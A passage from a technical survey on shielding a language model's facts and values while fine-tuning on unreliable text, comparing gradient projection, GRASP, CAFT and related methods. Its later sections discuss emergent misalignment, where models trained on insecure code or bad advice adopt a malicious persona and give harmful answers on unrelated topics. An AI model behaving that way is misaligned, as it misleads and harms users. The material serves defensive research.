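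Projection also leaves most of the update unchanged. Projecting against a single reference direction removes one dimension out of millions or billions, so any part of the slang's update that has no effect on the trusted statements stays the same. A smaller learning rate would slow the learning of the slang and the rumour equally.

### Evidence that the direction of an update matters

The argument assumes that a model loses facts because the gradients of new text oppose the gradients of those facts. Yang, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Parameter Learning*, tested this on five Qwen and Llama models of 1 to 7 billion parameters. They gave each model multiple-choice questions, then trained it on the correct answers to the ones it had missed. After ordinary training, the smallest Qwen model got wrong 21.4% of the questions it had previously answered correctly on MMLU, a broad test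 of knowledge, and 46.5% of those in a medical set.

The researchers took the dot product of the new training set's gradient with the gradient of each question a model had originally answered correctly, then ranked the questions whose product was negative. In the smallest Qwen model, the most negative third of these MMLU questions had a forgetting rate of 48.9%, compared with 1.4% for the third closest to zero. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the rates were 36.0% and 0.9%. The gap was wide in nearly every other combination of model and test, though one Llama model forgot the two groups of medical questions about equally often.

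However, a dot product depends on the lengths of the gradients as well as the angle between them. A question that the model only just gets right has a longer gradient than one it knows well. The most negative third therefore probably contains many questions that the model only just got right, and almost any training could have made it get them wrong.

Removing the opposing part of the gradient is a better test, because forgetting should then stop. It nearly did in the smallest Qwen model, which forgot 0.5% of the MMLU questions and 0.2% of the medical ones with A-GEM. Orthogonal Gradient Descent did about as well. But with both methods, the model learned only about 19% of the new MMLU answers, compared with 24.8% under ordinary training.

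Projection might also help merely by making updates smaller. Cai and Cao (2024) checked this in *O-Edit* while inserting 1,500 new answers into Mistral 7B, one after another. They started from MEMIT, an editing method that calculates the weight change for each new answer directly. After all the edits with MEMIT alone, the model gave its original answer to only 5% of unrelated questions. The stricter version of O-Edit, which projects each change against all earlier changes and against a gradient computed from Wikipedia, raised this to 53% and roughly halved the size of the total weight change.

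Cai and Cao then shrank the changes to about the same size in four other ways, such as removing their components along randomly chosen directions. None of these preserved more than 9% of the unrelated answers, and the random directions preserved 6%, so size alone doesn't explain the benefit. The comparison doesn't show how much of the benefit came from the Wikipedia gradient, though, because O-Edit also protected the earlier edits. The gain was smaller in Llama 3 8B, where 28% of unrelated answers survived.

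Yang and colleagues prefer a different rule, which freezes every weight whose entries in the two gradients have opposite signs. In the two-weight example from the previous section, with $f=(1,1)$ and $g=(-3,1)$, it would freeze the first weight and leave the update $(0,1)$. The fact loss and the text loss would each fall by $\eta$, whereas projection lowers the text loss by $8\eta$. To first order, freezing weights can never lower the text loss more in a single step than conflict-only projection does with the same reference and step size, because projection gives the permitted vector closest to $g$.

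In the experiments, however, the smallest Qwen model learned as many new MMLU answers with freezing as with ordinary training, and it showed no forgetting on the protected questions. The advantage must come from what happens over many steps or from how the researchers set up the competing methods. Freezing also permits only changes that lower the fact loss, so it partly trains the model on the trusted set.

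### The procedure step by step

*Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for preserving a model's general abilities while training it to refuse harmful requests. With forum posts in place of the safety data, the method works as follows.

1. The developer collects checked statements and sorts them into groups, for example one on muscle and another on diet.
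2. The program computes the gradient of the loss on a small batch from each group, without changing the weights.
3. It converts these gradients into perpendicular vectors of unit length, and drops any gradient that is almost a combination of the others.
4. It computes the gradient on a batch of forum posts and subtracts the component along each of these vectors.
5. It updates the weights. With an optimiser such as Adam, the subtraction should apply to the finished step, for the reasons given in the previous section.
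6. After a fixed number of steps, it returns to step 2 and computes new reference gradients at the current weights.

The developer should also keep some checked statements out of the trusted set, to test whether protection extends beyond it.

The trusted set can be small. Sun and colleagues used 200 examples per group, and 50 gave almost the same factual accuracy. The subject of the examples mattered much more. They tested factual accuracy with SimpleQA, a set of hard, short questions. The original Qwen2.5 7B answered 3.33% correctly, which fell to 1.57% after preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. Protecting a group of examples about helpfulness raised the score to 1.94%, while protecting a group about truthfulness raised it to 3.17%. Using both groups, each with its own direction, gave 3.35% and the best score for helpful and honest answers.

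Sun and colleagues also varied how often they recomputed the reference. Recomputing it every five steps gave the 3.35% result, and every ten steps gave 2.91%. Computing it only once gave 1.50%, slightly worse than no protection. The right interval depends on the training, since they recomputed only every 30 steps when fine-tuning on model answers. In that setting, projection lengthened training from 1 hour 49 minutes to 2 hours 56 minutes. Mixing 10,000 general examples into the training data took 4 hours 5 minutes.

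### What to compute the reference from

The procedure above uses the gradient of the loss on trusted statements. This is the simplest choice, but it can neglect the facts that the model knows best, whose loss gradients nearly vanish, as the previous section explained. The alternative is the gradient of the margin $m$, the difference in log-probability between the true answer and a false one. If a question has only two possible answers, and the model gives the true one a probability of $p$, the gradient of the loss on the true answer is

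$$\nabla(-\log p)=-(1-p)\,\nabla m .$$

At $p=0.99$, the loss gradient is one hundredth as long as the margin gradient. This makes no difference for a single fact, because the two gradients lie on the same line and their length doesn't affect the projection. It becomes a problem when the program averages over several facts.

A trusted set might contain 100 facts whose margin gradients have equal lengths and are all perpendicular. Suppose the model gives the true answer a probability of 99% for 99 of the facts and 10% for the last one. In the summed loss gradient, the last fact contributes $0.9^2=0.81$ to the squared length, and the other 99 together contribute $99\times0.01^2\approx0.01$. The reference direction therefore lies almost entirely along the last fact's gradient. If a forum post produced a gradient directly opposed to that of one of the other 99 facts, projection would remove about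 0.01% of its squared length.

Drechsel, Bytyqi and Herbold (2026), in *Understanding or Memorizing?*, ran into small gradients in practice while studying how language models choose between German articles such as "der" and "die". They were training a small network to compress gradients into a single number. The language models often predicted the correct article with such confidence that its gradient was close to zero, which made the training unstable. The researchers switched to the gradient for a wrong article as the network's input, and trained the network to reproduce the difference between the correct and wrong gradients. That difference is exactly the margin gradient with its sign reversed:

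$$\nabla(-\log p(y^+\mid x))-\nabla(-\log p(y^-\mid x))=-\nabla m .$$

Drechsel and colleagues mention the instability but didn't measure it, and they didn't use projection. Their example is about grammar rather than facts about the world, but the gradients were small for the same reason.

Using the margin gradient as the reference gives familiar and unfamiliar facts equal weight. It also holds constant, to first order, the quantity that Churina and colleagues used to test stored facts. However, the developer has to name a rival answer. A reference that protects "muscle shrinks" against "muscle turns into fat" may do nothing against a post claiming that muscle turns into water. The loss gradient covers every rival, though it gives most weight to those to which the model already assigns high probability.

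Weighting facts equally still leaves A-GEM's weakness, which is that it protects only an average. If the program sums the 100 margin gradients into one direction, projection removes only 1% of the squared length of a gradient that opposes a single fact. A developer who cares about one fact therefore needs to give it its own direction, or at least group it with facts whose gradients are very similar.

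Another option, used in *SafeGrad* (Yi, Li and colleagues, 2025), is to measure how far the model's predictions on trusted prompts have moved from those of the original model. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they separate. Its gradient is exactly zero at the start of training, so there is nothing to project against. Once the weights have moved by $d$, the gradient is approximately $Hd$, where $H$ is the Gauss–Newton matrix from the previous section. Conflict-only projection then blocks steps that would move the predictions further from the original ones and allows steps that bring them back.

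This reference relies on curvature, so it can protect facts whose loss gradients have vanished. It also needed fewer examples when Yi and colleagues trained models on partly harmful data. With ten trusted examples, the model gave harmful answers to 4.6% of test prompts, compared with 31.5% when the reference came from the ordinary loss. However, when the trusted set consists of facts, this reference preserves whatever the original model predicted, including its mistakes.

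A developer who has no list of facts can use the gradient of a general corpus, as Cai and Cao did. They summed gradients over Wikipedia text while keeping the weights frozen, then protected the main directions in the result. Of the corpora they compared, Wikipedia worked best, a collection of 100,000 factual prompts came second, and random characters came last. However, a corpus gradient is a poor way to guard one particular fact. It reflects the words the model predicts badly across the whole encyclopedia, so a sentence about muscle contributes almost nothing. Cai and Cao also gave recent edits priority by removing any overlap with a conflicting edit from the Wikipedia direction. A developer training on unreliable text would need to give the reference priority and remove the overlap from the new update instead.

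The last option is to protect the inputs at which the model looks up its facts. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEdit*, treat one weight matrix in a layer as a table. Its input represents a subject and a relation, such as "the latest Olympic Games" and "took place in", and its output represents the answer. They collect the inputs for 100,000 Wikipedia facts in a matrix $K_0$ and multiply each proposed weight change $\Delta$ by a projection matrix $P$, chosen so that

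$$\Delta P K_0\approx 0 .$$

This applies the null-space condition from the previous section to facts. The model's confidence in a fact doesn't matter here, because the input for a well-known fact is no smaller than for an uncertain one.

The condition holds only approximately because 100,000 inputs far outnumber the layer's dimensions, and they rarely leave any direction completely unused. Fang and colleagues therefore allow changes along directions that the inputs use very little. Protecting the facts with this reference could also make the forum's slang harder to learn, because a post that uses slang to talk about muscle probably produces inputs similar to those of the trusted sentences about muscle.

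### How close the experiments come

No published experiment appears to have projected the gradient of unreliable text against trusted facts and then measured both the facts and the style. The closest experiments protected something else, or protected facts from a different kind of training. For example, *Relaxing the Constraints* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) protects a model's earlier edits from later ones.

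| Work | What it protected | What the model was learning | Reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Answers the model already had right | Correct answers to other questions | Gradient on the known answers |
| Fang and colleagues | Facts outside the edits | 2,000 new answers, many of them false | Layer inputs for Wikipedia facts |
| Cai and Cao | Earlier edits and unrelated facts | Up to 1,500 new answers, many of them false | Earlier weight changes and a Wikipedia gradient |
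| Chen and colleagues | Mainly earlier edits | Up to 10,000 new answers, many of them false | Layer inputs for the earlier edits |
| Sun and colleagues | Truthfulness and helpfulness | Refusing harmful requests | Loss gradients on two trusted groups |
| Yi and colleagues | Refusal of harmful requests | A user's task, from partly harmful data | KL gradient on 100 trusted examples |

The closest work on protecting facts is by Yang and colleagues, who protected individual answers during ordinary gradient training. But the new answers were correct, and they had no reason to measure style. With A-GEM, one average gradient protected nearly all of 877 MMLU questions, so the questions' gradients must have had a lot in common, unlike those in the example with 100 facts. One possible reason is that every question asked for the letter of an option, so training may have shifted the model's general preference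 for some letters over others. Projecting against a single direction could prevent such a shift. A forum rumour changes one particular belief, and projecting against an average over hundreds of facts might do little to prevent that change.

The editing experiments do involve false claims. AlphaEdit's main test inserted 2,000 counterfactual answers into Llama 3 8B. Fang and colleagues report an average improvement of 36.7% over the best earlier method, but that figure covers overall editing performance, including how well the model adopts the new answers. The scores for preserved facts are more relevant here. On questions about subjects similar to the edited ones, the model scored 89.5 before editing, 67.9 after AlphaEdit and 51.6 after MEMIT, so the projection prevented a little over two fifths of the damage. In a second test, whose control questions were unrelated to the edits, the model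 scored 31.9 before editing, 32.6 after AlphaEdit and 18.5 after MEMIT.

For the forum, this suggests that facts close to the rumour are the hardest to protect. A large trusted set evidently doesn't make a model resistant to false claims in general. In the same experiment, the model still adopted 98.9% of the false answers with 100,000 Wikipedia facts protected. That counts as success in editing, where the user wants the new answer, but a developer training on unreliable text would want the projection to block the false answers.

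Chen and colleagues argue that strict orthogonality constrains the model too much. As edits accumulate, the protected subspace grows and less of each new gradient survives. They therefore give each protected direction two measures of importance. One adds up how strongly the inputs of successive edits have used the direction. The other turns the resulting ranking into a weight $\lambda_i$ between 0 and 1. The most important directions get a weight of 1, and the weights of the rest decline steadily to a minimum. The projected gradient is

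$$g'=g-\sum_i \lambda_i\,(g\cdot u_i)\,u_i ,$$

which is the ordinary formula when every weight is 1.

The gain over strict projection was small. In Llama 3 8B, the success rate rose from 97.1% to 99.0% for new answers and from 90.0% to 93.1% for rewordings of the same questions. Preservation of neighbouring facts fell from 75.3 to 74.1 in Llama 3 8B and from 78.9 to 78.4 in GPT-J, an older model. Someone who wants to insert answers would accept this trade, but for someone who wants to keep facts, the result is slightly worse than with strict projection.

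Partial projection is also riskier in ordinary training than in editing. An edit is a single change, so a weight of 0.9 reduces the harm to a tenth. A forum that repeats a rumour produces a similar gradient thousands of times. If that gradient stays constant, a model trained with a weight of 0.9 needs ten times as many steps to move the same distance, and a long training run can easily include that many.

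Sun and colleagues provide the best evidence that a trusted set can preserve factual performance during long training. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5 7B on 10,000 safety examples cut its SimpleQA score from 3.33% to 0.79%, but with projection it scored 3.61%. Llama 3.1 8B's score fell from 1.90% to 0.72% without projection and rose to 2.88% with it. However, the safety data didn't contradict the facts. The models may also have become less willing to answer rather than lost knowledge. Qwen's MMLU score fell only from 73.5 to 72.0, which suggests that it kept most of its knowledge. Projection by itself doesn't teach a model new facts, so Llama's rise above its original score also points to a change in how it answered.

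The same experiments also compared projection with training on more good data. Mixing in 10,000 general examples restored Qwen's SimpleQA score to 3.47%, almost as well as projection did, but weakened the safety training. On a test of resistance to harmful requests, the model scored 70.4 with the mixed data, 87.4 with projection and 90.5 with safety training alone. Projection preserved about as much factual performance and let the model learn more of what the new data was meant to teach. If this carried over to the forum, the model would keep its knowledge of physiology and learn more of the slang than it would from a mixture of posts and textbooks.

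Protecting layer inputs worked less well than protecting gradients in both studies that compared them during fine-tuning. With Gradient Projection Memory, which protects layer inputs, Yang and colleagues' smallest Qwen model forgot 17.4% of the MMLU questions, not much less than the 21.4% under ordinary training. In Sun and colleagues' experiment, the same method raised the SimpleQA score only from 0.79% to 1.06%. These results are surprising because protecting inputs offers the stronger guarantee in theory. One likely reason is that the method protects only the directions in which the inputs vary most, while the details that distinguish one fact from another may lie in the other directions.

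Yi and colleagues' training data most resembles the forum's, because it mixes useful and harmful examples without labels. They fine-tuned Gemma 3 4B on 1,000 examples, most of them film reviews to classify as positive or negative. When a quarter of the examples were harmful, the model gave harmful answers to 53.8% of test prompts after ordinary training. Adding 100 trusted examples to the data reduced this to 37.5%, and SafeGrad reduced it to 4.2%. All three models classified about 94% of the reviews correctly.

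Part of that improvement comes from SafeGrad adding the trusted gradient to every update, at full weight by default, which trains the model to behave like the original. When the trusted examples are instead mixed into the training data, they make up about a tenth of it and have correspondingly less influence. None of the competing methods used the trusted gradient at the same weight without projection, so the comparison can't separate the two effects.

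Refusal may also be easier to protect than facts. A hundred examples of refusing harmful requests all teach much the same behaviour, so a direction computed from them can cover requests that aren't in the trusted set. The fact that muscle doesn't turn into fat has no such connection with how much protein a person needs, so a direction computed from one may not protect the other.

Yi and colleagues' measurements also show that projection removes little of a harmful gradient. When a quarter of the data was harmful, the cosine similarity between the training gradient and the trusted gradient was $-0.05$, so projection would remove 0.25% of the training gradient's squared length. When all of it was harmful, the similarity was $-0.16$, and projection would remove 2.6%. In both cases the projected update would not raise the trusted loss to first order, but more than 97% of the squared length of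 even a purely harmful gradient would remain. In a forum post, the false claim may take up only a few words, so the post's gradient probably overlaps even less with that of any trusted fact. Projection does not remove the parts of the post's gradient that teach the rumour without affecting the trusted statements.

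## The case for removing the pattern the text carries

A trusted set protects only facts whose gradients resemble its own, and a developer can't list every belief that the forum text might change. The developer can instead take the reference direction from the forum text itself, which requires no list of true or false statements. The developer trains the model on the text once in the ordinary way, finds the main change to the weights, and then trains the original model again with that change blocked.

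In *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026) propose a method of this kind called GRASP (gradient projection of associated spurious patterns). They built it to stop a slant or a malicious tone in the training text from affecting what the model says about other subjects. They didn't test whether it protects facts.

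### How a hidden factor enters the training text

GRASP starts from a 2025 finding by Betley and colleagues. They fine-tuned models on 6,000 pieces of code with hidden security flaws, and the models then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect called emergent misalignment. When they presented the same code as material for a security course, the effect largely disappeared, so the code alone can't have caused it.

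Gilligan-Lee and colleagues attribute the difference to how people build datasets. The curators got their insecure code by asking a language model to write as someone concealing malicious intent. That decision produced both the task (writing insecure code) and a hidden factor (a malicious author). The two occur together in every example, so training on this data cannot separate them. Similarly, a developer who picks a weightlifting forum for its slang may also get its users' distrust of doctors.

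The hidden factor spreads to other subjects because a model's answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ depends partly on the kind of author, or persona $p$, that it imitates:

$$P(y\mid x)=\sum_p P(y\mid x,p)\,P(p\mid x).$$

Before fine-tuning, the model's distribution over personas, $P(p\mid x)$, suits the prompt $x$. For example, the model answers a child's question as a teacher would. If every training example has the same malicious persona, training raises that persona's probability for all prompts, including those about history or health.

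The model may still need to represent malicious authors for legitimate purposes, such as recognising malware. GRASP is therefore designed to leave the existing representation unchanged and to prevent training from increasing the model's reliance on it.

### The three stages

The developer first fine-tunes the model in the ordinary way with LoRA. The program then splits the change to each weight matrix, $\Delta W$, into its singular vectors:

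$$\Delta W=\sigma_1u_1v_1^{\top}+\sigma_2u_2v_2^{\top}+\dots,\qquad \sigma_1\ge\sigma_2\ge\dots$$

Each term responds to one pattern in the layer's input, $v_i$, and adds one pattern to its output, $u_i$, with strength $\sigma_i$. The program keeps $u_1$ and $v_1$ for each matrix and discards the rest of the first run. Finally, it resets the LoRA matrices and trains again on the same text, replacing each matrix's gradient $G$ with

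$$G'=G-(u_1^{\top}Gv_1)\,u_1v_1^{\top}.$$

This is the ordinary projection formula with $u_1v_1^{\top}$ as the reference direction.

The projection keeps $u_1^{\top}Wv_1$ at its original value. This quantity is linear in the weights, so small errors don't build up as the weights move away from their original values, as they do when the protected quantity is the loss on a fact. However, the guarantee covers only one number per matrix, not the model's behaviour, and further training may still produce the same slant through other changes to the weights.

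Gilligan-Lee and colleagues project the gradient before passing it to AdamW, which can partly undo the projection. In one of their models, projection reduced the share of the final weight change that lay along the blocked directions by a factor of 49 on average across 196 matrices. Chavan and colleagues found a far larger leak into blocked directions, probably because they blocked nearly all the directions in each matrix, while GRASP blocks only one.

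*Watch the Weights* (2025) also supports the idea that the largest singular directions carry what a model has learned in fine-tuning. It uses these directions for monitoring, and treats input activations that lie closer to them as a stronger sign that the model is expressing an acquired behaviour.

### What the method assumes and guarantees

Gilligan-Lee and colleagues model the gradient from training example $i$ as

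$$G_i=\alpha_i\,u_Sv_S^{\top}+\mu_T+\xi_i .$$

The first term is the hidden factor. They assume that it is coherent, meaning it pushes the weights in the same direction in every example and only its strength $\alpha_i>0$ varies. The task contributes an average push $\mu_T$ and a random part $\xi_i$, which averages to zero and has a typical size of at most $\tau$. They also assume that the task is complex, so that $\mu_T$ spreads about equally over $r_T$ directions and has strength at most $\lVert\mu_T\rVert/\sqrt{r_T}$ along any one of them. Insecure code, for example, includes many unrelated kinds of flaw.

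The remaining assumption is that the hidden factor is surprising. Pretraining gives a model no basis for predicting a malicious author behind every program, so learning this connection should produce large gradients. In symbols, the average strength $\bar\alpha$ is much larger than both $\lVert\mu_T\rVert$ and $\tau/\sqrt N$, where $N$ is the number of examples.

Under these assumptions, the identification theorem bounds how far the singular vectors can be from the hidden factor:

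$$|u_1\cdot u_S|\,|v_1\cdot v_S|\;\ge\;1-\frac{2\lVert\mu_T\rVert}{\bar\alpha\sqrt{r_T}}-O\!\left(\frac{\tau}{\bar\alpha\sqrt N}\right).$$

A value of 1 would be a perfect match. The proof sums the gradients over $N$ examples. The hidden factor's contribution grows to $N\bar\alpha$, the task's to at most $N\lVert\mu_T\rVert/\sqrt{r_T}$ along any one direction, and the random part's only in proportion to $\sqrt N$. Since $u_1$ and $v_1$ are the pair along which $\Delta W$ is largest, they must lie close to the hidden factor if it outweighs everything else. If the hidden factor is five times as strong as the average task push and the task has 16 directions, the match is at least 0.9, ignoring noise. If it is 0.4 times as strong, the bound is negative and guarantees nothing.

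The theorem on selective removal covers the second training run:

$$\text{share of hidden factor removed}\ge 1-O\!\left(\frac{\lVert\mu_T\rVert}{\bar\alpha\sqrt{r_T}}\right)-O\!\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt N}\right),\qquad \text{share of task removed}\le O\!\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{r_T}}\right).$$

With 16 task directions, the projection removes at most about a quarter of the length of the average task push.

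The guarantee looks weak for real training runs. In two of the experiments, $\sigma_1$ was on average 2.3 and 2.8 times as large as $\sigma_2$. If $\sigma_1$ measures the hidden factor and $\sigma_2$ the strongest part of the task, the identification theorem guarantees a match of only about 0.13 and 0.29, respectively. The true match could be much better, but the theorem can't show that, so the case for GRASP rests mainly on the experiments.

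### Three experiments

In the first experiment, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder, a 32-billion-parameter coding model, on the insecure code. The other two experiments used a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. In one, they trained it on 7,049 conversations containing subtly wrong medical advice. In the other, they trained it on 3,407 real Reddit documents about personal finance, 70% of them right-leaning and the rest neutral, and tested whether its views had shifted on subjects such as immigration and gun control.

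The main method compared with GRASP was concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT), which removes a direction from the model's activations during training. In the smaller model, the researchers used GRASP's singular vectors for the other methods too. Misalignment is the percentage of coherent answers that a judge model rated as misaligned. For insecure code, the table gives CAFT's lowest misalignment rate. Political lean runs from 0 (left) to 1 (right), and the medical and financial scores run from 0 to 5.

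| Training | Code: misaligned | Code: vulnerable programs | Medical: misaligned | Medical: task score | Political lean | Financial content |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 39.9% | – | – | 0.336 | 1.69 |
| Ordinary | 4.0% | 93.9% | 2.7% | 2.28 | 0.473 | 0.77 |
| Ablation during training | 0.5% | 84.8% | 1.3% | 2.85 | 0.459 | 0.87 |
| Ordinary, with ablation in use | – | – | 0.3% | 1.18 | 0.416 | 0.82 |
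| GRASP | 0.0% | 92.3% | 0.5% | 2.28 | 0.397 | 0.99 |

GRASP did best on insecure code. None of its 800 answers to general questions was misaligned, even when incoherent answers were counted. By that measure, the rate after ordinary training was 59.1%. The GRASP model still wrote vulnerable programs 98% as often as the ordinarily trained one, which is 97% of the increase that ordinary training produced over the original model. But these results took three passes over the data. After two passes, it wrote vulnerable programs 86.2% of the time, between the rates for CAFT's two versions (84.8% and 87.3%).

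Gilligan-Lee and colleagues also tried gradient projection with a direction computed from answers labelled as aligned or misaligned. After two passes, 3.3% of the resulting model's answers were misaligned, compared with none for GRASP. The singular vectors therefore seem to be a better reference than this direction, at least in this model.

In the medical result, misalignment fell fivefold, but few answers were involved. With incoherent answers counted, the number of misaligned answers fell from about 20 in 800 to about 5. Ablation in use, which removes the direction whenever the trained model answers a question, had a slightly lower misalignment rate, but the model then refused 65 of the 800 questions and gave much less of the advice that the data had taught it.

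In the financial experiment, GRASP reduced the rightward shift from 0.137 to 0.061. It also scored better on financial advice than ordinary training did, but every method left the model giving less substantial advice than it had before any training, and GRASP recovered only about a quarter of that loss. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues suggest that it did so by making the model rely less on Reddit's casual register. The judge also scored each answer's register, but they don't report those scores. A developer who wants the forum's way of writing would need them, since the projection may have removed some of it.

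The experiments also lack a comparison with stopping training earlier. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found consistent emergent misalignment in only 2 of 12 open models. Stopping early usually avoided both misalignment and a loss of truthfulness, while the models kept over 90% of their task performance. Early stopping requires less than one full training run, whereas GRASP requires two.

### Removing the direction from activations instead

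CAFT, which Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, changes the activations used to compute the weight gradients rather than the gradients themselves. At chosen layers, it replaces each activation vector $h$ with $h-(h\cdot p)p$, where the unit vector $p$ represents an unwanted concept, so the model has to learn the task without using $p$. After training, the developer turns the ablation off.

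Casademunt and colleagues looked for such directions by finding those in which fine-tuning changes activations most, and by using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into more interpretable features. They then interpreted the directions to choose the unwanted ones. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (Drake and Eberstadt, 2026) reports that CAFT cut emergent misalignment from insecure code about tenfold in the 32-billion-parameter coding model and sixfold in a Mistral model. Drake and Eberstadt ablated a single direction in a general-purpose 32-billion-parameter model. Misalignment was 2.0%, compared with 5.1% when they ablated a random direction, and the model wrote insecure code almost as often.

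Ablation affects training in two ways. In the forward pass, it changes how the model behaves, and so what it still has to learn. In the backward pass, it stops gradients from flowing through $p$, so training can't adjust what earlier layers put there. CAFT's developers later tested these effects separately in the two models. In one, the forward effect alone worked almost as well as the full method. In the other, it didn't reduce misalignment at all, while blocking only the gradients recovered most of the benefit. They don't know why the models differed.

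The result from the second model supports acting on gradients, but CAFT's effect on gradients is broader than GRASP's. For a matrix that writes directly into the ablated activations, the gradient is $\delta x^{\top}$, where $x$ is the matrix's input and $\delta$ is the gradient at its output. CAFT removes $p$ from $\delta$, which prevents any change in the matrix's output along $p$, whatever the input. GRASP blocks only the change that connects one input pattern to one output pattern. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, CAFT therefore blocks 4,096 dimensions of change and GRASP blocks one. GRASP's narrower block leaves the model freer to learn the task, but also freer to produce the unwanted output in response to other inputs.

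Removing a direction from a model's activations may work even when projecting gradients against it does nothing. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, found a small set of directions in a 14-billion-parameter model by comparing its activations on prompts that described the speaker as reckless or cautious. Removing these directions from the activations during fine-tuning on bad advice lowered misalignment from 27.7% to zero, but the model also stopped giving the bad advice it was supposed to learn. Projecting the weight gradient against the same directions left misalignment at 26.6%, compared with 26.7% without projection. The two tests trained different sets of matrices, so the comparison is not exact.

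Nadaf attributes the failure to a mismatch between the directions that represent the persona in activations and the directions in which training changes the weights. This favours taking the reference from a weight change, as GRASP does. But when Nadaf blocked directions taken from the weight changes of earlier fine-tunes, misalignment fell only from 22.6% to 20.9%.

### One slant or thousands of separate falsehoods

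The medical experiment is the most relevant one for a developer worried about false claims, and its result is discouraging. The task score measured how closely the model followed the instruction to give subtly wrong medical advice, and it was 2.28 with both GRASP and ordinary training. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues count this as success because they wanted to stop the bad advice from affecting other subjects without stopping the advice itself.

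Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, found much the same with a penalty on internal features. They identified 20 features in a model trained on bad financial advice, then penalised increases in those features during training. Across six kinds of training data, including bad legal and health advice, emergent misalignment fell by 93% on average, while the models' tendency to give the wrong advice they were trained on fell by only about 4%.

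These results suggest that different bodies of bad advice can share a pattern, though the overlap may be partial. Drake and Eberstadt compared the misalignment directions from insecure code and from bad medical, financial and sports advice. After they corrected for similarities common to all activations, the cosine similarities between subjects were only 0.03 to 0.27, compared with 0.75 to 0.84 between repeated runs on the code. If a forum's posters share a distrust of doctors, GRASP might still stop the model from applying that distrust to vaccines. It may not stop the model from learning individual false claims about muscle, because those claims need not have any direction in common.

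Suppose the forum has 4,000 posts that make 400 different false claims, with ten posts for each. Each post's gradient has a part of length 1 that teaches its claim, which doesn't overlap with the parts for other claims, and a part of length 0.3 that teaches the forum's tone. Over all the posts, the tone adds up to 1,200 and each claim to 10. The largest singular direction is the tone, so GRASP would block the tone without blocking any of the 400 false claims, which is the opposite of what the developer wants.

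If 2,000 posts repeated the same rumour, its gradients would add up to 2,000 and GRASP would block the rumour instead of the tone. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues also prove a version of their theorem for blocking several directions at once, which they choose by looking for a large drop between neighbouring singular values. But the theorem recovers only the space that these directions span, so the developer would still need another way to tell the tone from the rumour.

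Training seems to need more directions for facts than for a general skill, even though real facts are not perfectly separate. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models*, trained LoRA adapters on 17 reasoning and knowledge tasks, and raising the rank from 1 to 64 changed the average accuracy by only 0.003. However, when Zheng, Warichet and colleagues (2026), in *Learning New Facts with QLoRA*, trained a model on anonymised geographical associations from OpenStreetMap, a public map database, it learned fewer of them at low rank. *Understanding LoRA as Knowledge Memory* (2026) also reports that an adapter's capacity for new knowledge is limited and grows with its rank.

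One result from Gröger and colleagues points the other way. They replaced everything an adapter added with a single vector per matrix that was the same for every input. This kept 88% of the gain for traits such as answering in French or like a pirate, and 74% for a letter cipher and an arbitrary table of words. So even arbitrary associations can depend largely on vectors that don't change with the input. But the tables had only 26 entries, which could easily fit into vectors with thousands of numbers, so this is weak evidence about thousands of unrelated claims.

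The same study casts doubt on whether a dominant direction indicates anything unwanted. Even on ordinary tasks, the shared vector accounted for 89% of the squared size of LoRA's update. LoRA itself may also contribute to the gap between $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$. When Gröger and colleagues trained updates without a limit on rank, the largest singular direction typically held only about 2% of the squared length, compared with 60% in GRASP's medical experiment.

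*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) partly shows what the dominant direction contains in a model trained on false facts. It compared activations on unrelated web text before and after training. In a model trained on false claims about baking, the average difference corresponded to words such as "culinary" and "masterful". Adding this difference to the activations made the model write in the style of a baking manual. The difference therefore carried the subject and format of the training documents, but there was no clear sign that it carried the false claims.

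Mixing unrelated text into the training data mostly removed this difference, although it sometimes made the models learn the intended claims less well. Slocum and colleagues trained models on such a mixture, and the models still stored false claims. A model can therefore probably store a false claim without much of the shared difference. If so, blocking the difference would not protect the fact.

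Nadaf's measurements also suggest that tone would tend to dominate the pattern GRASP picks. The directions for style overlapped by 0.80 between subjects such as medicine and code, while those for the reckless persona overlapped by 0.51. About 82% of the persona's shared directions lay outside those for style, so the two are largely distinct. But GRASP picks the strongest coherent pattern, and in forum text that pattern is more likely to reflect how people write than whether their claims are true.

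A developer could try to isolate the falsehoods by training one copy of the model on the original posts and another on corrected versions, then using the difference between the two weight changes as the reference. The tone would largely cancel out. But correcting the posts requires finding the false claims first, which GRASP was meant to avoid.

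## The case for shaping the update by other means

A projection can only remove part of an update. It can stop a forum post from teaching the model that muscle turns into fat, but it can't teach the model something better instead, such as that many lifters believe this. It also applies the same linear rule to every gradient, and the rule is only as good as its reference direction.

Researchers have therefore tried other ways to control what a model learns from a text. They have trained a separate network to correct the gradient, limited how far the model's predictions can move, restricted which weights can change, and discarded part of the finished update.

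### A learned correction to the gradient

Penman (2026), in *Epistemic Goggles*, trained a module that makes a language model learn documents as fiction. The module adds a correction to the gradient during fine-tuning, so that the model learns the claims in the documents and also learns that they are untrue. The documents carry no label, because negation neglect would make a label largely useless.

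The module works on a LoRA adapter, $BA$. For every token, it receives three inputs at each weight matrix: the activation $x$ that enters the matrix, the gradient of the loss at its output, and the adapter's current output $BAx$. Together these describe the text at that point, the change that ordinary training would make, and what the adapter has already learned. A small nonlinear network turns them into a correction $r$, averaged over the tokens of the document. The optimiser then applies the sum:

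$$\phi\leftarrow \mathrm{Adam}(\phi,\;g+r),$$

where $\phi$ stands for the adapter's weights. The module has no role once training ends, and the developer is left with an ordinary LoRA adapter.

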